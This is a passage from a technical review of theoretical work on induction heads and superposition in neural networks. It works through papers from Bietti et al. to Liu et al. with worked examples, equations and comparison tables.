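| H3 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 23.8 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena (based on long convolutions) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mamba | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

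Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Of the three position encodings that the Mamba team tried with attention, xPos, which its inventors designed for longer sequences, did best. Every model in the table was perfect at the training length of 256 tokens, so the experiment shows that what the transformers learned there stopped working on much longer sequences, not that they are bad at induction.

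The Mamba paper attributes the model's success on the induction heads task to its ability to remember the relevant token and ignore everything in between. A fixed-size state can do this easily when there is only one thing to remember. An induction head in a language model can look up what followed any earlier token in the prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, a fixed-size state would have to hold far more to do the same. Mamba's perfect score at a million tokens is therefore weak evidence that it can recall information from a long document. There is better evidence that selective memory helps with language in general. When the Mamba team put their selective layer into the H3 architecture, perplexity fell from 10.30 to 8.95 in models with about 350 million parameters.

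### Weights as associative memories

Theorists wanted to know how training produces the circuit. In *Birth of a Transformer* (NeurIPS 2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues built a dataset that requires both knowledge stored in the weights and information from the prompt. They took the 65 characters in a small Shakespeare corpus and counted how often each bigram, or pair of adjacent characters, occurs. Most characters in the generated sequences follow these global frequencies, but a few characters act as triggers. Each trigger is followed by the same character throughout a sequence, and that character is chosen at random for each sequence. If "q" is a trigger, "m" may follow it throughout one sequence and "x" throughout the next.

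A network can't predict which token follows a trigger the first time the trigger appears in a sequence, but it can copy that token on later occurrences. There, a two-layer transformer was right more than 99% of the time when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% of the time when they varied. One-layer transformers were right about 55% of the time. When the triggers were constant, the second-layer head responded only to those it had seen in training. It would probably fail Olsson and colleagues' test, which uses random tokens, but Bietti and colleagues reasonably call it an induction head because it matches and copies as the original circuit does.

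To follow the learning process, they treated each weight matrix as an associative memory, a lookup table that stores pairs of vectors:

W = Σ_ij α_ij · v_j · u_iᵀ

Suppose that the input vectors u_i all have length one and are nearly at right angles to one another. Multiplying W by u_i then returns the vectors v_j paired with it, weighted by α_ij, plus a little noise from the other pairs. Random vectors meet this condition well in high dimensions, since in d dimensions their dot products are only around 1/√d. The induction circuit needs three such tables:

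- In the first layer, a table pairs each position with the one before it.
- In the second layer, a table pairs each trigger with the altered copy of it that the first layer has written at the next position.
- The second layer's output table pairs the character it attends to with the vector that raises that character's logit.

Another table, in the feed-forward layer, can store the global bigrams. Bietti and colleagues froze the rest of the network at random values, which let them check at any point in training what share of the pairs each table had learned.

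The network learned the global bigrams first and the induction head more slowly. Within the head, the output table had to be learned before the attention tables. Attention starts out spread evenly, so the head averages over the whole sequence. The correct character is always in that average, while any other character is there only by chance, so the output table can learn from the average before the head attends to the right position. Once the output table works, attending to the right position reduces the loss, which gives the attention tables a useful training signal.

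Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps are enough to learn the circuit, one each on the output table, the second layer's attention and the first layer's attention. This shows that ordinary training can assemble the circuit from simple statistics. But the networks have only one head per layer, and the analysis fixes the embeddings, which a language model would learn. They write that understanding language models will probably require more elaborate models.

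### From copying to counting

In Bietti's data, a trigger has only one successor per sequence, so copying is enough. In real text, a word may already have had several different successors. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. They drew a new chain for every training sequence, usually with two or three possible tokens, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from that sequence alone.

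To predict the token after A B A A B A, a unigram strategy counts tokens regardless of order. Two of the six are B, so it gives B a probability of 1/3. A bigram strategy counts only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, A. These were B, A and B, so it gives B a probability of 2/3. A "statistical induction head" implements the bigram strategy by attending to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and averaging them.

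With so little data, 2/3 is slightly overconfident. If all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, as in most of these experiments, the best estimate adds one to each count:

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times token j has followed token i, N_i is the number of transitions from i so far, and k is the number of possible tokens. For the example, this gives (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 3/5.

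Edelman and colleagues compared the output of a two-layer attention-only transformer with each strategy during training. The transformer started with uniform guesses, quickly moved very close to unigram counting and stayed there for a long time. Its loss then dropped suddenly as it switched to bigrams, and its predictions came close to the best possible. Its final attention patterns matched the two-layer circuit. One-layer transformers never made the switch. When each token depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through four stages, from uniform guesses to counts of three-token sequences.

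The evidence suggests that the unigram phase slows learning of the bigram solution rather than serving as a helpful intermediate step. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains for which unigram counts carry no information, the network learned the bigram solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. A simple mechanism that appears early can therefore delay a better one. The same may happen in language models that go through similar stages, though the paper leaves open how far its findings extend to natural language.

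Nichani, Damian and Lee proved a more general result in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (ICML 2024). In their task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change. If the parent is always the previous token, the sequence is a Markov chain. If each even position depends on the odd position before it, the sequence is a list of question-answer pairs, much like a few-shot prompt.

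Nichani and colleagues showed that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores the pattern of parents in the first attention layer. That layer's gradient measures how much information pairs of tokens carry about each other. Information can only be lost along a chain, so a token's parent carries more information about it than a more distant ancestor does, and the largest entries in the gradient mark the parents. For Markov chains, the first layer becomes a previous-token head and the whole network becomes an induction head. The paper uses "induction head" to mean a network that averages over all earlier matches, which gives 2/3 in the example above. The proof requires sequences much longer than the number of possible tokens, whereas Bietti and colleagues needed the reverse. Neither condition fits language models well, since the number of tokens in a prompt ranges from a few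 to more than the size of the vocabulary.

These theories also assume that each sequence has a new chain, or at least new successors. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (Lepage, Mary and Picard, 2025) tested the effect of limiting the number of chains. The researchers trained two-layer transformers of different widths on 1 to 10,000 chains, each with 30 states. With few chains, the networks memorised the transition probabilities, attended evenly to everything and failed on new chains. With many chains but a width of 32 or less, they learned neither to memorise nor to estimate. The induction pattern appeared only when the number of chains and the width were both large enough. But a single chain was sufficient if the researchers relabelled its states at random for each sequence, which made memorising useless. As in Reddy's experiments, whether a network used its context or memorised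 depended partly on the training data.

### What one layer cannot do

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a proof that holds for any training method. Experiments can't establish this, because a better training method might succeed where the tested ones failed. The paper defines the task as an exact function that outputs, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank if there is none. This definition doesn't involve probabilities or specify a mechanism.

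The proof turns the task into a problem about communication. Alice knows a list of k bits, and Bob knows which one he wants. Alice doesn't know Bob's choice and can send only one message. To be sure that Bob gets the right bit, her message must contain at least k bits. Now suppose that Alice's list is 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit. They can write this as a sequence in which Alice's bits fill the even positions and Bob marks his choice with a question mark just before the bit he wants:

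0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The correct output at the final question mark is 0, the bit that Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, the attention score for each of Alice's tokens depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark. Alice can therefore compute her share of every head's weighted average without knowing where Bob put his mark. She sends Bob these partial averages and their total weights, and he adds his own share to get the answer. For h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision, her message has about h · m · p bits. The message needs at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so h · m · p must grow at least in proportion to n.

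This limit does not apply to two layers, because the first can attach Bob's question mark to the bit after it. Two layers need only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of n. Doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the proof's lower bound on the size of one layer, but adds only a constant number of bits to the precision that two layers need. The theorem does not cover the smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues gave to some one-layer models, because they mix the previous token into each key.

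However, the result barely constrains large models in practice. For a single layer with 100 heads, 10,000 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, the product is 16 million, well above the length of most prompts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that such a layer could do the task, though it doesn't prove that it could.

The same three researchers had already proposed a harder version of the task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), also at ICML. In the string "baebcabebdea", which ends in "a", the previous "a" is followed by "b", so the ordinary answer is "b". The 2-hop task repeats the step from that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so the answer is "c". If a conjecture from the theory of parallel computation holds, transformers of moderate size need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of k to perform k hops. The k-hop task may be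 a better model of multi-step reasoning than of the copying that the original heads do.

Others kept the single lookup but lengthened the pattern to match. A k-th-order induction head attends most strongly to positions where the preceding k tokens are the same as the last k tokens of the sequence. Nichani and colleagues had needed k heads in the first layer for this, and later work needed three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each suffice for any k if the network also has MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size. The first head packs the recent tokens into one vector with weights that are powers of three, much as a number packs several digits, so the second head can compare whole contexts at once. Training may not find a solution even when a network can represent it. The paper's proof that gradient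 descent finds an induction head covers only k = 1, in a simplified network. When Edelman and colleagues trained attention-only models with single heads on three-token patterns, the models got no further than bigrams.

### Choosing a rule and smoothing the counts

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, criticised the Markov-chain studies for fixing in advance which earlier token matters, when in language that depends on the context. They therefore kept the transition probabilities the same across all sequences and varied the lag, the distance back to the token on which the next one depends. The network has to infer the lag from the sequence.

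Suppose a token usually repeats the one it depends on. In A B B A B B, every token from the fourth onwards matches the token three places earlier, while lags of one and two fit much less well. The lag is therefore probably three, and the next token is probably A. An ordinary statistical induction head would instead count what followed earlier Bs and favour B by two to one.

Their construction uses three attention layers. The first scores how well each possible lag explains each token, the second averages these scores over the sequence, and the third copies from the position that the best lag points to. Transformers trained on the task showed similar attention patterns, and two-layer attention-only models couldn't solve it. The third-layer head still copies from the context, but it doesn't search for an earlier copy of the current token, which had been the defining feature of induction heads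 since 2021. The result makes it plausible that language models contain circuits for choosing between rules. Researchers would need a new test to find one, since the usual test with repeated random tokens is designed to identify ordinary induction heads.

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (ICML 2026), D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues returned to ordinary matching and questioned whether induction heads simply count. Exact counting works badly with longer contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion two-token contexts, most of which never occur in a given prompt, and exact counts assign zero probability to any continuation not yet seen. Older statistical language models handled this by smoothing, for example by blending in counts from shorter contexts or adding a small constant to every count. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues showed that the two-layer circuit can smooth in both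 of these ways.

Earlier proofs had made the attention weights so large that the head attends only to exact matches. With moderate weights, other positions still get some attention. In A B A A B A, five tokens have a predecessor. Three of them follow an A, and two of those three are B. The other two follow a B, and both are A. If a match counts w times as much as a mismatch, the head gives B a probability of

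2w / (3w + 2)

This is 2/3 when w is very large, 1/2 when w is 2, and 2/5 when w is 1 and context has no effect. For longer contexts, the weight grows exponentially with the number of positions that match, so a partial match gets some weight, but less than a full one.

Many models also start each sequence with a special token. If the head gives that token constant attention, it can add the same pseudo-count to every possible continuation. In the example, with w very large and the starting token weighted at 2w, the estimate for B becomes 3/5, the value that the add-one formula gives. D'Angelo and colleagues found that trained transformers used partial matches when they had no starting token and pseudo-counts when they had one. The transformers combined both methods when similar contexts had similar continuations.

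This is probably the most useful of the theoretical results for interpreting real induction heads, because it shows that attending to imperfect matches can be good estimation rather than a poor implementation of the circuit. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that heads in large models match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The 2026 result supports only part of that, because it covers contexts that share some of the same tokens but not different words with related meanings.

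### Different answers to the same problem

The string A B A A B A shows how far the definitions have drifted apart:

| Work | What the induction head does | Result for A B A A B A |
|---|---|---|
| Sanford and colleagues | Returns the token after the latest match | B |
| Nichani and colleagues | Averages over all matches | B with probability 2/3 |
| Edelman and colleagues | Approaches the best estimate for a random chain | B with probability near 3/5 |
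| *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* | Weights contexts by how well they match | B with probability between 2/5 and 2/3, without a starting token |

Some theorists state how their versions of the induction head differ from others. Nichani and colleagues point out that their task uses every earlier match, while the task of Bietti and colleagues uses the most recent one. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) calls the original mechanism the "vanilla" induction head to distinguish it from other formulations. In other work, a new meaning has replaced the original one. Elhage and colleagues used the term for a single attention head, one of many in a trained model. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, credits them with coining it for a transformer that performs a pattern-recognition task, and then defines the induction head as a function from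 strings to strings.

Treating the induction head as a function allows a proof to apply to every network that computes it, but such a proof can't show which mechanism a language model uses, or how much of its in-context learning depends on that mechanism. The function has also kept changing. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) defines the induction head task as reporting, for every letter of the alphabet, whether it has already followed the current letter. For A B A A B A, the answer is yes for both A and B, so it doesn't indicate which is more likely to come next.

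## Superposition as a mathematical model

Theorists who studied induction heads had to design their own small tasks, but those who studied superposition could use the toy model from Anthropic's post of 14 September 2022, a network whose equation fits on one line. Elhage and colleagues used it to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and to find out when this happens. Several later papers kept the equation and changed the data, the task or the training.

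### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = W · x

x' = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ · W · x + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The column W_i is the direction that represents feature i in the m-dimensional space, and b holds one constant, or bias, per feature. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i. When feature j is also active, feature j adds W_i · W_j times its strength to that reading. Elhage and colleagues call this unwanted contribution interference.

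In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network minimises the squared error weighted by each feature's importance I_i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x'_i)²

This set-up is based on the assumptions that real features are rare (most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King), that there are more of them than neurons, and that some are more useful than others. Elhage and colleagues support these assumptions with examples rather than measurements.

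Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, much like principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method of compressing data. The loss of a closely related linear model shows why:

Σ_i I_i · (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j · (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, representing an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than its overlap raises the second. The ReLU changes this balance when features are sparse. Most nonempty inputs then have only one active feature, and for those inputs a negative overlap adds no error because the ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero.

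The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and the bias is zero. If the network uses the dimension for one feature, it cannot recover the other, and the average loss is p/3. If it represents the two in opposite directions, it recovers either one perfectly when only that feature is active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two feature values, which makes the average loss over all inputs p²/3. With p = 0.1, the average losses are 0.033 and 0.003.

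If the second feature has only a tenth of the first one's importance, sharing the dimension beats ignoring that feature only when p is below about 0.18. The better arrangement switches abruptly at that point. Elhage and colleagues found such sharp boundaries both in trained networks and in calculations of this kind, and call them phase changes. In a larger model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the network first packed the less important features together as sparsity rose, and at high sparsity all the features overlapped.

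### Five features in two dimensions

A network with two dimensions for five features of unequal importance stores the two most important at right angles when the data are dense. At 80% sparsity, it stores four as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth. At 90%, it stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon of vectors with length one, neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.309. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. Suppose that only feature 1 is active, at full strength:

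| Reading | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 5 (neighbours) | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| After the ReLU, no bias | 1 | 0.309 | 0 |
| After the ReLU, bias of −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |

The bias removes the remaining interference but also lowers the correct reading by 0.309. Longer vectors can make up for this. If their squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, a feature at full strength comes out as exactly 1 and its neighbours as 0. But a feature at strength 0.5 comes out as only 0.28, and anything weaker than 0.31 comes out as 0. In trained networks, the bias is therefore only slightly negative and the vectors are only somewhat longer.

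Two active features can cause a worse error. With vectors of length one and a bias of −0.309, two neighbours at full strength both come out correctly. But if features 1 and 3 are active instead, each largely cancels the other and both readings are zero, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a reading of 0.309. The output then omits both active features and includes an inactive one. Superposition works despite such errors only because they are rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with equally important features that were each active 5% of the time, and at that rate only about 2.3% of inputs contain two or more active features.

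### Geometry with many features

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature scores 1 / (1 + 2 · 0.309² + 2 · 0.809²) = 2/5.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions rather than spreading smoothly. These included 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). The network had arranged the features in small groups at right angles to one another, so that features interfered only within their own group. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible. Elhage and colleagues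 thought this geometry was almost too elegant to be true, and probably in part a peculiarity of the toy model. They were more confident that superposition itself, and the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several, would occur in real networks.

A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles, but recovering features accurately takes more dimensions than fitting them in. Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing to show that the number of dimensions, m, must grow at least in proportion to n · p · log(1/p), where n is the number of features and p is the probability that a given feature is active. For a given sparsity, the number of recoverable features is therefore at most proportional to the number of dimensions, though the ratio can be large if features are very rare.

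### The attached comments

Most of the outside comments report replications. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced every plot in two sections of the post and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities, and the sudden jumps that features make between arrangements during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn replicated other parts. All of them wrote their own code from a description in an early draft, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results. The replications can't show whether language models behave the same way.

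The new arrangement in Tom McGrath's exact solution occurs when two dense, important features share one dimension. The network gives them nearly the same weight, about 1/√2, and outputs their average for each. With equal importance and no bias, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's loss when p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that the loss can have two separate minima, which might explain the sudden jumps during training.

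Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained why the dimensionalities add up to roughly m. When the vectors are evenly spread, each D_i is close to the vector's leverage score, and leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix.

Other commentators built on the post. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, who had co-written the post, changed the architecture and training of toy models so that each neuron represented one feature, in some cases without raising the loss. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture used a sparse autoencoder to recover known features from toy data, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive.

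Neel Nanda's comment is about the assumption that features are directions. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello, and could only read the board state from its activations with a non-linear probe. Chris Olah predicted that a linear probe would work if the network used different features. Nanda found that the network represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white, and that a linear probe can read this. The prediction could have failed, so the result is good evidence for linear features in that network. It isn't evidence of superposition, because features can be linear without overlapping.

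### Capacity as a budget

Redwood's own paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), appeared the month after the post. It defines a feature's capacity as the same fraction as D_i above. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and together they can't exceed the number of dimensions. A network that minimises its loss allocates capacity wherever a little more of it reduces the loss most. If returns diminish, several features end up with part of a dimension each, but if returns increase, it is better to give each feature a whole dimension or none, which explains why so many features in Anthropic's experiments had a dimensionality of exactly 0 or 1.

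To get exact answers, Scherlis and colleagues changed the task from storage to computation. Their network has to output a weighted sum of squares, Σ_i v_i · x_i², using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Here v_i is the importance of feature i. The solution depends on the kurtosis k, the average of x_i⁴ when features have mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. If λ is a threshold set by the total budget, then a feature

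- gets no capacity if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1),
- gets a whole dimension if v_i is above λ, and
- shares dimensions if v_i is in between.

Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, k, is above 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its values are uniformly distributed around zero when it is active, k is 1.8/p, so superposition requires p to be below 0.6. At p = 0.1, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of the threshold for getting a dimension of their own.

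Both toy models show this pattern, but their geometry differs. Anthropic's network often splits its features into many small groups, while in Redwood's all the features that share capacity form one large group. With small groups, one can choose neurons that each mix only a few features, but in a large group every neuron mixes many. Two networks with the same number of features per dimension could therefore differ a lot in how hard they are to interpret.

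Both models explain polysemantic neurons by a shortage of dimensions. In a preprint of December 2023, Lecomte and colleagues showed that such neurons can also arise when a layer is wide enough to give each feature its own direction. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), random starting weights can push several features toward the same neuron, and a penalty or noise that favours sparse activations can then keep them there.

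If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron by accident. The survey concludes that polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. To establish it, researchers would have to show that more features can be recovered from a layer than the layer has dimensions.

### Computing with overlapping features

Superposition would be of limited use if a network had to separate the features before every calculation, so the 2022 post included a second model, which had to output the absolute value of each feature. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons and 100 features learned to represent more than 40 of them.

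In one such network, Elhage and colleagues found a trick they call asymmetric superposition. A neuron takes in one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and its output weights for them are 1/2 and 2 respectively, so both features come out at the right size. The second feature interferes with the first's output by a factor of only 1/4, while the first interferes with the second's by a factor of 4. Another neuron then suppresses the second output whenever the first feature would incorrectly raise it.

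Later theoretical work studied logical operations instead of absolute values. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) studied on/off features and a task they call the universal AND, in which a single layer computes, for every pair of features, whether both are on. A neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(b_k + b_l − 1), where b_k and b_l are 0 or 1. With a dedicated neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

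The same neurons can detect many different pairs of features if few features are on at once. Suppose that each neuron adds up a random 5% of the features and subtracts 1. If there are 20,000 such neurons, about 50 of them include both features in any given pair. The average output of those 50 is 1 if the pair is on and everything else is off. If only one feature in the pair is on and a third feature is too, the average should be 0 but is typically about 0.05, because about one in twenty of those neurons also includes the third feature. The error grows with the number of active features, so the method depends on sparsity, as the storage model does.

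*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) added the lower bounds that earlier work on this problem lacked. A lower bound is a size below which no network can do the task, however it is built or trained. A counting argument illustrates why such limits exist. A network design that can reorder 1,000 features in any way needs a different parameter setting for each order. Distinguishing that many settings takes about 8,500 bits, no matter how the features overlap.

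These constructions prove that a suitable network exists, but not that training finds it. Adler and Shavit credit Hänni and colleagues with the most relevant result on this point, that randomly initialised networks are likely to emulate their construction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) followed up with a trained toy model, which learned a dense circuit with two weight values in its first layer. Freezing the first layer at random values still produced a similar pattern in the second. The paper suggests that if sparse features already lie in sufficiently random directions, a linear readout can approximate any logical circuit with some error. In that case, a network may need little specialised structure to compute in superposition, and there may be no tidy circuit to find.

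### Superposition and scaling laws

The best-known academic use of the toy model so far addresses a different question, why larger language models have lower loss. Researchers had observed that loss falls roughly as a power of model size, but disagreed about the reason. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Liu, Liu and Gore at MIT, proposed that much of the loss comes from interference between features when a model represents more of them than it has dimensions.

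They kept the network and the independent, sparse features, but made two changes. Features differ in how often they occur rather than in a separate importance weight, so feature i is active with probability p_i. The experimenters also set the amount of superposition themselves instead of leaving it to the data. In the 2022 post, making features sparser increased superposition but also changed the task, so nobody could isolate the effect of superposition on the loss.

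Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, a training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Strong decay shrinks the weights so much that the network represents only the most frequent features. They also used negative decay, which pulls each feature's vector towards length one, so that rare features are represented too. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With strong decay, the number of represented features was close to m, and with negative decay nearly all n features were represented.

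In the weak regime, where few features overlap, the loss comes almost entirely from the features that the network leaves out:

L ≈ (4/3) · Σ p_i, summed over the features not represented

The factor 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. If the feature frequencies p_i fall with rank i as 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.5, doubling the width m reduces the loss by only 29%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

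In the strong regime, every feature has a vector and the loss comes from overlaps. For ν vectors of length one in m dimensions, the average squared overlap can't be less than

(ν − m) / (m · (ν − 1))

The pentagon meets this bound exactly, with an average of 3/8. When ν is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m. Squared error grows with squared overlap, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues found this scaling with 10,240 features whose frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. The rule fails if frequencies are very uneven. Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps small, and rarer features beyond that number interfere more. The measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), though Liu and colleagues did not derive this formula.

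To compare this with real models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its vector is the corresponding row of the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Average squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

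The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so an untrained matrix would pass the same test. The exponents are more informative, but wider models are usually deeper as well, and the toy model has no layers to represent depth. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues fitted width and depth separately and obtained exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. The width exponent is very close to the prediction, but other theories also predict a loss of 1/m, for instance because errors average out when many neurons perform the same function. Liu and colleagues reply that those theories describe networks with more neurons than they need, which is the opposite of superposition. A more direct test would change the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its width fixed, as they did in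 the toy model.

The paper was one of three runners-up for the best paper awards at NeurIPS 2025. According to NeurIPS, the selection committee thought it showed that superposition is "the primary mechanism governing these laws". The May 2025 version calls superposition only "an important mechanism" and acknowledges that the researchers had not solved the toy model rigorously or studied why language models are in the strong regime.

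### Features that occur together

Words and concepts don't occur independently. Elhage and colleagues tested features that were always active together and found that the network tended to store them at right angles. When it lacked room, it placed them close together, and with still less room it merged them into one. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, extended this to text and argued that interference between related features can help.

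If two words always appear together, a network can represent both in a single dimension without error, and without a ReLU, by giving each the weight 1/√2. When both are present, each output is 1/2 from the word itself plus 1/2 from its partner, which adds up to the correct value of 1. McGrath found the same weights for dense, independent features, where they return only the average of the two.

Prieto and colleagues, at Imperial College London, trained the 2022 network on inputs that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. They distinguish linear superposition, in which a linear decoder can recover a feature despite the overlaps, from non-linear superposition, in which recovery requires something like a ReLU. A simpler experiment with 12 features, correlated as if around a circle, produced both. The network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would, when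 it had fewer than six dimensions, and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten.

In the Wikipedia network, the months of the year also formed a circle, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or the band members' surnames when one of them was the only word in the input, but it explained more than half of their variance in real passages. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias still helped by preventing false positives when related words occurred without "Beatles".

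It is less clear how much of the network relies on helpful interference. In a version with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as being in linear superposition and 4,073 others as non-linear. But a linear decoder can also recover a word that has a dimension almost to itself, and very frequent words are the most likely to have one. The months and the Beatles are better evidence, because the researchers traced what the surrounding words contributed in those cases.

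They also found that weight decay encourages linear superposition, whereas Liu and colleagues used it to suppress superposition. The two results are compatible. Storing d features separately takes vectors with a total squared length of about d, while the linear solution needs only m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the average vector in the linear solution would have a length of about 0.14. With their cut-off of 1/2, Liu and colleagues would have counted most such words as not represented. Their data also contained no correlations that could have made such short vectors useful.

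A circle in a network's activations doesn't always come from superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network arranged the cities as a map because coordinates are useful for the task, even though no pair of cities occurred more than once. A researcher who finds a neat shape therefore needs to check whether the features in it tend to occur together.

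These results complicate the use of methods that look for one direction per feature. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that such methods return the five vectors of a pentagon as five separate items and lose the information that they form a pentagon.

### Lags and assumptions

The lags run from the post of September 2022 to each paper's first date, usually that of its preprint.

| Work | Date | Lag in months | Kept from the toy model | Changed or dropped |
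|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherlis and colleagues | October 2022 | 1 | Independent features of unequal importance | Computes a sum of squares instead of rebuilding the input |
| Lecomte and colleagues | December 2023 | 15 | Small networks with known features | No shortage of dimensions |
| Hänni and colleagues | August 2024 | 23 | Sparse features | On/off values; weights constructed rather than trained |
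| Adler and Shavit | September 2024 | 24 | More features than neurons | Logical tasks; adds lower bounds |
| Liu and colleagues | May 2025 | 32 | The network; independent, sparse features | Frequency replaces importance; weight decay sets superposition |
| Prieto and colleagues | March 2026 | 42 | The network | Correlated words from real text; no importance weights |

Redwood published its paper a month after the post because it had early access to the results, and Olah drew one of the paper's figures. Liu and colleagues mention no such early access in their paper, which they presented at NeurIPS on 4 December 2025, 1,177 days after the post.

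## Superposition tested in trained networks

Toy models show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Researchers who looked for this in trained vision and language models often also asked whether individual neurons are worth studying. These are separate questions, because a network could store more features than it has dimensions and still have individual neurons worth studying.

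### Why crowded layers can have readable neurons

Individual neurons can be a good unit of study even in a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Many researchers concluded from the work on superposition that networks do represent more features than dimensions, and that neurons are therefore a poor unit of study. The architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, illustrates why the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, while its 32 MLPs have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. A neuron that fires adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. Even if every neuron stood for exactly one feature, which would make neurons ideal units of study, the model would still be writing hundreds of thousands of features into 4,096 dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap.

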